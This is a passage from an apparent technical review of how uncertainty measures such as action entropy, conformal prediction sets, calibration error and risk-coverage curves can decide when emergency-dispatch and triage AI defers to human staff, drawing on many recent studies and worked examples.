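An alternative is to calculate entropy over the actions the system may take:

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

The sum covers only the K permitted actions, so the maximum is log K. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (Xu, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) used this measure for a retail customer-service agent with 17 possible actions (calling one of 16 software tools or replying to the customer). The paper avoided token entropy because free-form reasoning inflates it, while fixed formatting and copied details lower it.

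Action entropy also has limits as an uncertainty signal. With correct data, its median in that study was about 0.005 on a scale up to 2.83, so most decisions already looked almost certain. The researchers then gave the agent false records. A false payment identifier never changed the most likely action in the 16 cases where entropy had room to change. A false order status sometimes did, and it caused 15 such changes over the following steps. Nine of these were to actions that alter records, and none was to checking the data again.

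The experiment used one model and replayed fixed sequences of actions, so it doesn't show how often a live dispatch system would fail. But the weakness should carry over, because dispatch software also depends on records from other systems. If a location service returns the wrong street, the model may still assign a 99% probability to "send an ambulance". Action entropy would then be close to zero, because it measures uncertainty about which action to take and not about the address. A dispatch gate therefore needs a separate check on the details of each action.

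It also needs its own rules about which actions count as the same. Sending either of two identically equipped ambulances from one station is effectively the same decision, so a split between them shouldn't trigger deferral, but sending a basic crew instead of a paramedic crew is a different decision. Lin and colleagues note that standard tools for comparing sentences can't supply these rules, because the rules depend on the task.

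### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction produces a set of answers instead of a score. A service starts with past cases whose correct answers it knows and that it didn't use for training. For each one it calculates how badly the model fitted the correct answer, for example:

s(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x)

It then chooses an acceptable miss rate α, sorts the n scores from lowest to highest, and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If that cut-off is q, the set for a new case is:

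C(x) = {y : 1 − p(y | x) ≤ q}

With 999 past calls and a miss rate of 5%, the cut-off is the 950th score. If that score is 0.70, the set includes every category with a probability of at least 30%. The call about the man at the kitchen table gets two categories, "ambulance" and "same-day assessment". The clearer version of the call, with 96% for an ambulance, gets only one. A natural gate acts when the set contains one category and defers otherwise. Lin and colleagues describe a robot planner called KnowNo that carries out the action if the set contains only one and asks a person for help if it contains several.

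A 95% conformal prediction set will contain the correct answer at least 95% of the time, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, provided that new cases resemble past ones. It is doubtful that they will in a disaster.

The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so the error rate can be higher among those the gate lets through. Suppose 600 of 1,000 calls get a single answer, 50 of those answers are wrong, and the remaining 400 calls get larger sets that always contain the truth. The sets contain the truth for 950 calls, which meets a 95% guarantee. But the system acts alone only on the 600 single-answer calls, where 50 errors make the selective risk 8.3%.

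A set can contain the right diagnosis and still lead to the wrong action. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, address this by adding a penalty for harmful actions on cases that are probably severe. On chest X-rays from a COVID-19 dataset, the share of severe cases that received a harmful action fell from 4.68% to 0.54%. The method was more cautious on other cases, which raised the average loss on the study's own scale from 0.391 to 1.181. Always taking the safest action would have given an average loss of 2.935.

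Li and Yu also show that rare conditions can provide too few cases to establish a low error rate. Their method made no harmful errors on 42 cases of squamous-cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. By the 3/n rule, the true error rate could still be about 7%. After correcting for the many policies and groups they tested together, the upper limit was 21.6%, so they did not claim that the rate was below 5%. The study used existing images and no human reviewers, so it provides little evidence about deferral in practice, but the same calculations apply to emergency calls.

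### Tracking uncertainty as a case develops

An emergency call unfolds over minutes, and software may have to find the location, judge the urgency and choose a vehicle. Its confidence in each step isn't enough to determine its confidence in the whole task. If ten steps each succeed 99% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole task succeeds about 90% of the time. If the errors are linked, multiplying the probabilities gives the wrong answer. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that depend on the same coin flip, each succeeding half the time. Multiplying gives a 25% chance that both succeed, but the true chance is 50% if both succeed on heads, and zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

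Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, instead estimates the chance that the whole task will succeed and updates it as the model works. In the theoretical version, the estimate is kept as log-odds:

ℓₜ = ℓ₀ + Σ λ(eₛ)

The starting value ℓ₀ reflects how often the model succeeds in general. Each new piece of evidence e, such as the entropy of the latest token, adds λ(e), the logarithm of how many times likelier that evidence is in successful runs than in failed ones. Suppose the chance of success starts at 60%, or odds of 1.5. Evidence that is twice as common in failed runs halves the odds to 0.75, or a 43% chance. A second piece of such evidence lowers the chance to 27%.

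For the main experiment, Shaikh used a simpler version that estimated success from running averages of three token-level signals. A small language model tried 257 programming tasks, and automatic tests checked whether each solution worked. When the estimate fell below a threshold, a larger model took over.

The running estimate was no better than guessing at first, with an AUROC of 0.51, but rose to 0.76 by the end. The momentary signal was much less reliable. Failed runs generally had higher entropy than successful ones, but between about 25% and 55% of the way through, this gap disappeared and briefly reversed. Some wrong solutions had low entropy during that period while some correct ones had high entropy, so a gate that reacted only to the latest tokens could have stopped runs that would have succeeded.

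Early handover also reduced the number of tokens needed. A threshold that handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through, raised accuracy from 62.3% to 74.7%, while the two models together produced slightly fewer tokens than the small model alone. Waiting for the small model to finish before deciding gave similar accuracy but took 41% more tokens than the small model alone. Each token from the larger model takes more computation, so these token counts overstate the computation saved.

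The accumulated estimate still depends on the evidence going into it. In a simulation, Shaikh gave 30% of failing cases the same signals as successful ones. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the system asked for help less often, because those failures looked like successes.

A call gate could use the same idea and keep a running estimate instead of reacting to the caller's last sentence. But a dispatcher may be on another call, unlike the larger model in Shaikh's experiment, which was always available. The estimate was also weakest early on, when handing over a stroke call would help most. Programming tasks come with tests that show whether the answer was right, but a dispatch centre may never learn what happened to a patient.

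Language models also appear to triage poorly while a conversation is still unfolding. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested six models at five points in conversations between nurses and patients. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the reference urgency, the best model reached 0.295, while three clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.929. This doesn't contradict Shaikh, whose running estimate comes from a separate calculation, not from the language model's own judgement. But a good estimate of failure wouldn't improve triage this weak, and would mainly lead the gate to defer most of the calls.

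### Whether elaborate signals improve decisions

More information about uncertainty seems as if it should lead to better decisions, but two direct tests gave disappointing results.

In *Brief Is Better*, Qi (2026) tested an entropy gate on small language models that had to choose a software function and fill in its details. The gate used action entropy, calculated from the first token of each function's name, to set whether the model wrote up to 32 tokens of reasoning before acting. Across 200 tasks, the main model was right 44.0% of the time without reasoning and 64.0% when it always reasoned briefly. The best entropy gate also reached 64.0%, and it could not have scored lower, because a high enough threshold makes the model reason every time. Choosing the better option for each task would have reached 74.0%, but entropy didn't identify the tasks where the model should skip reasoning.

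One reason is that entropy over function names doesn't measure how hard the details are. The model could choose a function with high confidence and still fill in the details wrongly, much as a dispatch system could have high confidence in sending an ambulance but send it to the wrong address. Beyond that, the result applies only weakly to emergency AI, because Qi's gate never handed a case to anyone, and a signal that can't predict when brief reasoning will help might still predict when a person should take over.

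The second test is closer to a deferral gate, although its subject is a river. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied software that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C, a level that can harm salmon. Their system, EcoTrust, combines six groups of signals to estimate the chance that a prediction is wrong:

- the model's confidence
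- its entropy
- disagreement within an ensemble
- conflict between a weather-based and a river-based prediction
- conformal prediction
- distance from the training data

It then compares the expected loss from acting with that from asking a reviewer. It assigns a loss of 1 unit to a review, 3 to a false alarm and 100 to a missed warm day.

On 1,208 test days, the six signals ranked errors slightly better than the model's confidence alone (AUROC 0.889 against 0.869) but led to worse decisions. EcoTrust's daily cost was 0.567 units, compared with 0.416 for a rule based only on the model's confidence. Most of the difference came from extra reviews, since EcoTrust sent 44% of days to a reviewer and the simpler rule sent 31%. An automatic rule that considered costs but never requested a review had a daily cost of 0.596 units, only slightly higher than EcoTrust's.

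Better ranking didn't reduce the total loss from misses and reviews because AUROC measures ranking across the whole range of cases, while the decision to review depends on one part of that range. If a miss is counted as 100 times as bad as a review, a "safe" prediction needs review whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%. EcoTrust had to learn that boundary from 1,195 days with about 98 errors, which is very little data for telling a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk.

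Yu and colleagues then tried 12 other prediction models. This time they compared the six signals with recalibrated confidence, which is the model's own confidence corrected using the same past errors, separately for "warm" and "safe" predictions. The six signals had a lower cost for seven of the models, but their average cost was higher by 0.008 units a day, a difference too small to separate from chance. Most of the elaborate system's gain over raw confidence therefore seems to have come from recalibration, not from the extra signals.

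Emergency services face a similar imbalance between a missed case and an unnecessary review, and they also have few confirmed errors to learn from, so that part of the result should carry over. Other parts may not. The river task was so easy that a model using only the month was right 94.1% of the time, against 92.7% for the main model, which left little for extra signals to add. An emergency call with poor audio, an uncertain location and a frightened speaker has more separate sources of error, so a second signal could be more useful. The study also simulated its reviewers and treated each review as the same burden however busy they were. When the researchers moved the system to ten other river stations, its check for unfamiliar data flagged every day of data at every station, so it sent everything to review. A river manager might tolerate that for a while, but a dispatch centre couldn't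 review every case during a flood.

Even a very good prediction of failure is useful only if handing over to a human improves the outcome, as *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) argues for language-model agents. If the caller has hung up and the address is missing, the dispatcher may have no more information than the software had.

Most services can sensibly start with the model's own confidence, recalibrated on their past calls, and add separate checks for errors it can't reflect, such as a bad transcript or a wrong address. They should add another signal only if it reduces the harm from bad decisions on calls that the developers didn't use to build the gate. A higher AUROC alone doesn't justify making callers wait for the extra signal.

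## Testing whether the signal is calibrated

A service can test an uncertainty signal by running the system on past cases with known correct answers and comparing the signal with the system's mistakes. The test should measure calibration and discrimination separately. Published tests on triage and disaster tasks have mostly shown overconfidence. In two that separated high-risk cases from the rest, the signal was least reliable for the high-risk cases.

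### Choosing the test cases

The test needs held-out cases, which the developers haven't used to train the system, adjust its confidence or choose its threshold. They should come from the service that will use the system, because a threshold that works on one set of cases may fail on another. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, took confidence thresholds meant to keep five models' error rates at or below 20% on school science questions and applied them to questions about common misconceptions. All five models exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Calls from two neighbouring counties probably differ less than those two sets of questions, but a service can't know that without testing.

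A threshold's false-alarm rate can differ even between batches of cases from the same source. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested two thresholds for spotting patients who needed further questions, each of which had a false-alarm rate of at most 10% on one batch of cases. On a second batch from the same benchmark, the rates were 15% and 16%. The second batch had only 98 cases where a false alarm was possible, so chance may explain some of the rise.

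Related cases should count as one. If 20 people call about the same crash, a system that misjudges the first call will probably misjudge the others, so the 20 calls provide little more evidence than one.

Someone also has to establish the right answer for each case. What the crew found or the hospital diagnosed is better evidence than the category the call-taker chose. The service should review a random sample of confident cases as well as complaints and deferred calls, because otherwise it will miss cases where the AI was confident but wrong and nobody complained.

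### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

The next step is to group the cases by stated confidence. A reliability diagram plots each group's average confidence against its accuracy. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The table shows results from an invented test on 1,000 calls.

| Average confidence | Calls | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
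|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 5 points |
| 75% | 200 | 130 | 65% | 10 points |
| 90% | 300 | 255 | 85% | 5 points |
| 98% | 400 | 388 | 97% | 1 point |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of cases in group b, N is the total, and acc(b) and conf(b) are the group's accuracy and average confidence. For these calls, ECE is 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 4.4 percentage points. Researchers usually write this as 0.044, though some write 4.4.

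The result depends on how the tester groups the calls. Wide groups can hide errors that cancel out, while narrow ones contain so few cases that chance produces gaps. A small average gap can also hide a serious problem with one type of call. Suppose the 300 calls at 90% confidence are 150 falls, all rated correctly, and 150 cases of chest pain, of which the system rates 105 correctly. The group's gap is only 5 points, but for chest pain it is 20. A service therefore needs a separate diagram for each type of call where a mistake could kill someone.

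### The Brier score and the risk-coverage curve

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

B = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − rᵢ)²

For each case, c is the confidence and r is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower score is better. A mistake made at 98% confidence adds 0.96 to the sum, and one made at 55% adds 0.30. If every call in the table had its group's average confidence, the score would be 0.123. A system that was right equally often but stated 82.3% confidence on every call would score 0.146. The Brier score therefore depends on how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones as well as on how well calibrated it is. When systems give a probability to each of several categories, researchers often sum the squared errors over all of them, which produces larger numbers that can't be compared with these.

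A curve of selective risk against coverage matches what the gate does more closely. To draw it, the tester starts with the most confident cases, then adds less confident ones and recalculates the error rate each time. In the invented test, the system would get 3% of calls wrong if it handled only the 400 it was most confident about, 8.1% if it handled the top 700, and 17.7% if it handled them all.

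*Lightweight Machine Learning for Classifying Disaster-Related Social Media Posts* (2026) has enough data to draw this curve for a real classifier. The signal is the margin between the classifier's two highest scores. The paper gives accuracy for each fifth of the messages, ranked from largest margin to smallest, and the selective risk in the last column is calculated from those accuracies.

| Messages handled alone | Accuracy of the fifth just added | Selective risk |
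|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| 40% | 96.6% | 2.3% |
| 60% | 91.6% | 4.3% |
| 80% | 76.6% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 50.4% | 17.2% |

A relief agency could let this classifier sort 60% of messages alone and cut the error rate to a quarter of the rate with no gate. The margin isn't a probability, so its calibration can't be measured, but it ranks errors well enough to be useful.

### Good calibration with poor ranking, and the reverse

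The table compares two systems over 1,000 calls. The first, from the earlier example, assigns 90% confidence to every call and gets nine in ten right. The second is equally accurate but badly overconfident, and its mistakes all fall in the group of calls where its confidence is slightly lower.

| | Constant system | Overconfident system |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 90% on every call | 99% on 800 calls, 97% on 200 |
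| Errors | 100, anywhere | None of the 800, 100 of the 200 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.102 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.094 |
| AUROC for errors | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Best use of a gate | None | 800 calls alone with no errors |

The constant system scores better on both ECE and the Brier score, even though a gate can't use its signal. With the threshold at 98%, the overconfident system would make no errors on the 800 calls it handled and would pass the other 200 to a dispatcher.

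Both patterns occur in real tests. You et al. compared five models with a baseline that ignored the patient and always gave the same four probabilities, based on how often each action had been right in earlier cases. The baseline's ECE was 0.009, far better than the models' scores, which ranged from 0.133 to 0.317, because it always recommended non-urgent care with 36% confidence and was right about 36% of the time. Its weakness showed in the Brier score, summed over four categories, which was 0.730 compared with 0.610 for the best model.

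In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and other models for the probability that a patient in a written description needed emergency care at once. The models separated emergencies from other cases well, with AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99, but most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated. These AUROCs measure how well the models ranked patients by need, which is slightly different from ranking their own mistakes. A service could still use such probabilities safely if it chose its threshold from reviewed cases and didn't take a stated 10% literally.

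### What recalibration can repair

A common method of recalibration, Platt scaling, uses past cases to fit two numbers, a and b:

new confidence = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

The logit turns a probability into log-odds, and σ turns the result back into a probability.

Shen tested this on eleven small language models that can run on a laptop. Such models could be useful to emergency services because they keep working when the network fails. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. Every model's median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% on both sets of questions, regardless of how often the model was right. Larger models were better calibrated mainly because their higher accuracy was closer to the confidence that models of every size stated.

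Gemma3-1B, one of the smallest models, answered 25.5% of the science questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.687. Platt scaling cut the ECE to 0.030, so the model's confidence then accurately reflected that it was usually wrong. But the AUROC for errors was 0.516, which means its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and the only sensible gate would defer every question.

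Shen proves that this limit is general. If a correction always gives the case with higher confidence a higher corrected value, the cases stay in the same order. For any threshold used before the correction, there is a threshold afterward that lets through the same cases, with the same errors, so the risk-coverage curve doesn't change. Recalibrating each predicted category separately, as Yu and colleagues did for "warm" and "safe" days on the Columbia River, can change the order because it applies more than one correction.

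The calibration method also matters. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number, so it can't move a confidence from above 50% to below 50%. It therefore can't calibrate a model that always states more than 50% confidence but is right less than half the time, which was the case for eight of Shen's 22 combinations of model and question set. Isotonic regression, which fits a series of steps, reduced the number of distinct confidence levels from an average of 20 to about five, leaving fewer places to set a threshold.

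Calibrated probabilities are still useful because a service can combine them with the harm from each possible mistake. *Calibrating Conditional Risk* (Vasilyev, Wang et al., 2026) estimates the expected loss for a case by taking the loss if each category were the true one, multiplying it by that category's probability, and adding up the results. For example, a system might rate a call as minor with 97% confidence. If the other 3% is the chance of a sprained ankle, with a loss of 2 units, the expected loss is 0.06, but if it is the chance of a stroke, with a loss of 100 units, the expected loss is 3. This calculation needs accurate probabilities for every category, so a service that plans to use it should test them all, not only the probability of the top answer.

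### Certifying a model to answer alone

A low error rate in a small test may be luck. Shen therefore used 200 questions to calculate an upper limit on each model's true error rate at 95% confidence, and certified a model to answer alone only if that limit was low enough. Only three of the 22 combinations passed with a maximum error rate of 20%:

| Model and questions | Coverage in the final test | Error rate in the final test |
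|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, science | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, misconceptions | 43.6% | 14.2% |

None passed at the 10% error limit. Qwen2.5-14B probably met that standard on science questions, given its 8.1% error rate on a much larger test set, but 200 questions weren't enough to prove it. An emergency service would need an error rate far below 10% for most actions, and proving that would take many more cases. The certificate also assumes that new cases resemble the ones tested.

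Shen's models are small and well behind the current frontier, and the results cover only confidence stated in words. Han, Shin and colleagues got better results from larger models in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* by combining stated confidence with agreement among 20 repeated answers. The combined score detected errors with an AUROC of 0.826 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.767 for GPT-5, whose ECE was 0.098. The test used 94 quiz cases, none chosen for being an emergency.

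### Sixteen language models in a German emergency department

*Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these calibration tests on real triage. It used the records of all 16,107 adults who walked into a German university hospital's emergency department between October 2023 and February 2024. Each model rated the patients' urgency on the five-level Emergency Severity Index and stated its confidence.

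Agreement with the nurses' ratings, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, 1 is perfect agreement, and larger disagreements count more heavily. Only a prompt that led the model through triage step by step reached 0.75, which is close to the agreement between human raters. The researchers concluded that this kind of prompting appeared to matter more than the model's design or size.

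Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.099 to 0.355, and the models were systematically overconfident. If a model with an ECE of 0.355 stated 90% confidence on average, it would agree with the nurse only about 55% of the time, compared with about 80% for a model with an ECE of 0.099.

When the researchers repeated the test, results varied substantially in 23% of cases. A gate that relies on a single run might therefore let a patient's rating through on one attempt, then defer the case or let through a different rating on the next. Repeating the question would expose many of these cases.

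Agreement on whether to send the patient to the emergency department or an urgent care practice was much worse, at 0.30 or below for every model. A hospital might be tempted to automate that choice to ease crowding. The patients all walked in, so the results don't cover people who arrive by ambulance.

Agreement between language models and human raters also varies widely in other studies. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* cites earlier results ranging from 0.125 to 0.899 on simulated and selected cases. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, seven models, including two versions of GPT-5, rated 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki. DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed most closely with the physicians, at about 0.467.

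### Newer models

Yamin and colleagues' results are much better than those from the German hospital, but their models had an easier task. The models read complete written descriptions and only had to separate clear emergencies from the rest. The main analysis left out 384 borderline cases, and when the researchers counted those as emergencies in a larger set, AUROC fell to between 0.88 and 0.94. The 64 emergencies in the main analysis were also just four different emergencies, each in 16 versions that an earlier study had written by changing details such as the patient's race and sex.

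You et al. tested models on incomplete information, which is closer to an emergency call. At each of 135 points in 62 cases, the model chose between asking for more information, self-care, non-urgent care and urgent care. GPT Sol made the best choices overall, but its ECE was 0.241, higher than GPT Luna's (0.203) and DeepSeek Flash's (0.133). At 37 points the right choice was to ask for more information. GPT Sol chose this at ten of them, and no other model did so at more than four. The researchers had switched off extended reasoning to keep responses fast, so the same models might do better with more time.

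The fifth model, Jev, returns probabilities directly. When asking for information was one of four options, it recognised three of the 37 points where information was insufficient. When the researchers asked it separately whether the information was sufficient, it caught 36 of them and also wrongly flagged 54 of the 98 points where the information was sufficient. A gate built on that question would stop the system at two-thirds of all points, but it would rarely let the system act on too little information.

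*MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), from Cortico Health Technologies, tests whether still newer models escalate patients who need more than routine care. Claude Opus 5.5 missed 1.9% of serious cases and unnecessarily escalated 27.7% of benign ones. GPT-6 Astra missed 2.2% and unnecessarily escalated 27.3%. Both miss rates are low, but the patients were synthetic, and the company, which sells clinical software, set aside many of the harder cases. The benchmark scores decisions and doesn't measure calibration, so a service that wanted to use a model's confidence to decide when it can act alone would have to test that confidence first.

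### When the reference ratings are wrong

The German study measured agreement with nurses, who also make mistakes. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and states 90% on every patient, while the nurses are right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated to the model's. Model and nurse will both be right for 72% of patients and will give the same wrong rating for at most another 2%. The model will therefore appear overconfident by 16 to 18 points, entirely because of the nurses' errors. A model trained to copy nurses' ratings may instead look better calibrated than it is, because it repeats their mistakes.

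Lansiaux (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, compared nurses' triage ratings with those of three senior emergency physicians at a hospital in Lille. The physicians reviewed 657 triage conversations without seeing the nurses' ratings, and at first disagreed with one another on 155. Measured against the physicians' eventual consensus, the nurses had an F1 score of only 0.303, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases with false alarms, but the two ratings differed by more than one level in only 47 cases. The paper also lists the same number of patients at each urgency level for the nurses as for the physicians, which is hard to reconcile with so much disagreement. The physicians' initial disagreement is stronger evidence than the nurses' score that many patients have no obvious correct rating.

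Errors by nurses could therefore account for some of the ECE in the German study. They can't explain the 23% of cases in which a model's answers varied substantially between runs, because that comparison doesn't use the nurses' ratings.

### A triage model that can answer "Don't know"

*I don't know* (Abdulai, Storm and Ehrlich, 2025) avoided ratings by predicting a recorded outcome, whether the hospital would admit the patient or send them home. The study used 560,486 adult visits to three hospitals between 2014 and 2017, and tested its model on 56,000 visits. The model used conformal prediction to output "Don't know" when it couldn't narrow its prediction to one outcome at the chosen confidence level.

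| Confidence level | "Don't know" | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0% | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| 60% | 4.9% | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 34.5% | 0.88 | 0.99 |

Sensitivity is the share of admitted patients that the model correctly identified, and specificity is the corresponding share for patients who went home. The signal clearly separated easier cases from harder ones, since both figures rose as the model answered fewer cases. But at the 90% level, the model was wrong about 12% of the admitted patients it gave an answer for, predicting that they would go home. As with other conformal guarantees, the 90% is an average over all patients.

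In a department that sees 200 patients a day, that level would leave 69 for staff to assess without a prediction. The study didn't measure how well staff assess those patients, so we don't know whether the whole arrangement is safer. Admission is also an imperfect measure of urgency, because a patient with a severe allergic reaction may need treatment within minutes and still go home that evening.

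### When deferral leaves the harder patients behind

Deferral doesn't always improve results on the cases a model keeps. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested an entropy gate on models that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients. The main model, MedFuse, combined health records with chest X-rays. Its average AUROC for separating patients with a condition from those without was 0.739 without the gate, and 0.705 among the cases kept with the gate, averaged over a range of thresholds.

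The overall ECE was just 2.08 points, but when the researchers calculated the error separately, it was 49.2 points for patients who had the condition and 8.9 for those who didn't. They describe this as severe overconfidence about the less common group.

Some of that difference comes from how ECE is calculated. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition and a model gives every patient a 10% chance of having it. It then predicts "no" with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, so its overall ECE is zero. But among patients who have the condition, it is always wrong at 90% confidence, a gap of 90 points. A large gap for the rare group can therefore mean that the model can't recognise those patients, even if its probabilities are correct on average. Either way, entropy is low for these patients, so the gate lets the system act on a wrong prediction.

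A lower AUROC among the remaining cases also doesn't prove that the overall error rate rose. The gate may have kept many patients who were obviously well and a few sick ones who looked just like them. The error rate could then fall even though the model missed nearly every remaining sick patient.

The attempted repairs give another reason not to rely on ECE. Temperature scaling reduced ECE slightly, to 1.97, and left the gated AUROC at 0.705. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the gated AUROC to 0.764 but worsened ECE to 4.88. A service that picked the version with the lowest ECE would have rejected the one that worked best with a gate. The improvement varied greatly between conditions and wasn't statistically significant for most. The study covers one set of intensive-care data, so the result may not hold for emergency calls.

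### Evidence from disaster tasks

Researchers have tested calibration more often for wildfires than for some other disaster tasks. *Uncertainty-Aware Wildfire Smoke Density Classification from Satellite Imagery* (2026) reports a well-calibrated signal, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.027 on 6,299 image patches. The signal was also informative, since accuracy fell from 99% to 65% as the uncertainty score rose. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025), an ordinary neural network was overconfident at every confidence level, and versions that modelled uncertainty explicitly were better calibrated.

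Results on fire spread again distinguish calibration from error ranking. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Wildfire Spread Prediction* (2026) compares an ensemble with a method that learns from it and needs less computation. The two had similar calibration but differed more in how well they ranked errors. *FireGraphNet* (2026) also reports the two properties separately, and *Modular Deep Learning Mechanisms for Auditable Next-Day Wildfire Spread Prediction* (2026) includes both ECE and the Brier score in its test procedure. For cameras that detect flames, *Learning to Calibrate for Reliable Visual Fire Detection* (2025) uses ECE to compare detectors whose reliability diagrams look alike.

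The flood evidence is more worrying. *Flood Risk Follows Valleys, Not Grids* (2026) maps flash-flood risk across Himachal Pradesh, in northern India, and uses conformal prediction to give each estimate a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The ranges did so 82.9% of the time overall and 96.3% of the time in low-risk areas, but only 45.3% in high-risk areas and 59.3% in very high-risk ones. The paper nevertheless recommends prioritising very high-risk areas with narrow ranges, because the model predicts high risk there with little uncertainty. Given how often the ranges missed in those areas, a narrow one is weak evidence that the estimate is right. The maps show long-term risk, and calibration could differ for forecasts of a particular flood.

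For crisis messages, the margins described earlier rank errors well. *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification* (2026) uses expected calibration error to compare classifiers, following a study by Gupta and colleagues that covered ten disasters. A language model's stated confidence looks less promising. In *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (2026), a model rated the plausibility of earthquake tweets, and its confidence scores clustered at the maximum.

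Calibration tests are hard to find for building damage. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the field's main benchmarks, including the widely used xBD, rely on F1 and similar scores. Those scores use only the final labels, so a model could lead the xBD rankings without anyone checking whether buildings it marks as "destroyed" with 90% confidence are destroyed 90% of the time. Suitable methods exist, and *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies one to aerial images.

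*From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a set of guidelines for maps made from satellite data, compares publishing uncertainty without checking its calibration to reporting accuracy without a test set. It suggests a companion map that marks where the makers verified calibration, where they tested it indirectly, and where they only inferred it. After an earthquake, a commander could use such a map to see which districts' confidence scores had some evidence to support them.

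### How many severe cases a test needs

A test can include thousands of calls and still reveal little about the worst mistakes. The 3/n rule is a shortcut for the exact upper limit after n independent cases without an error, which is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 cases this limit is 0.99%, so a system that catches all 300 strokes could still miss about one stroke in 100. One miss in 300 raises the limit to 1.6%, and three raise it to 2.6%. Shen's method uses the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) calculation and also corrects for trying several thresholds and keeping the best. If the service tries 20 thresholds on the same 300 strokes and finds no misses at the one it chooses, the limit is 2.0%.

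To measure how often it misses strokes, the service needs all 300 cases to be strokes. If one call in 100 is a stroke, it will need about 30,000 calls to collect them. A centre that confirms 50 strokes a year would need six years, by which time the software and the callers may have changed. It could pool cases with other centres, but it would have to check that the system performs similarly in each one.

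The service could also include extra severe cases in the test. This would give a better estimate of the miss rate, but it would distort ECE and selective risk, which depend on how common each type of call is. The service would have to weight the cases back to their normal proportions before calculating either.

Several of the triage studies are too small to rule out dangerous miss rates. A model that caught all 64 emergencies in Yamin and colleagues' main analysis could still miss up to 4.6% of emergencies in wider use, even if the 64 had been independent. Lansiaux's 657 conversations included only four patients at the highest level of urgency, so a system that rated all four correctly could still miss about half of such patients.

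## Unfamiliar events, missing data and faulty sensors

An uncertainty signal that worked on thousands of past calls can fail in a disaster. A flood, for example, changes what callers describe, how common each emergency is and which sensors still work. The signal may not rise in response, because the system calculates it using the same inputs and training as the prediction it is supposed to check.

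### Why unfamiliar cases can produce high confidence

An ordinary classifier divides 100% among the categories it knows, so it can't answer "none of these". It also extends the patterns it has learned beyond the range of its training data. Suppose a system uses a water gauge to estimate whether an underpass has flooded:

log-odds of flooding = 0.1 × (level in cm − 50)

The training data ranged from 20 to 80 cm. The formula gives a 73% chance of flooding at 60 cm and 95% at 80 cm. If the gauge breaks and sends 999, its code for "no reading", the log-odds jump to 94.9, the probability rounds to 100%, and entropy falls almost to zero. The gate then lets the system close the road, even if it is dry. An ensemble might not help, because every model in it could have learned that higher numbers mean more water.

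Ordinary inputs can mislead the system too. A caller with a headache and dizziness rarely has carbon monoxide poisoning, and a well-calibrated classifier might put the chance at 2%. After an ice storm cuts the power, some people run generators indoors. If this raises the odds of poisoning twentyfold, the true chance for a caller reporting the same symptoms is about 29%, but the classifier still gives 2%. A check for unusual inputs won't flag the call, because the caller's words are ordinary.

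### When an overall guarantee hides one hazard

Conformal prediction doesn't remove the problem, because its guarantee usually requires exchangeability, meaning that the past cases and the new one are equally likely in any order. A sudden run of flood calls breaks that condition.

Even when the guarantee holds, it can hide very poor results for one type of emergency. Suppose a centre uses 95% conformal sets and later checks them against 1,000 calls with known outcomes:

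| Type of call | Calls | Sets containing the truth | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 800 | 784 | 98% |
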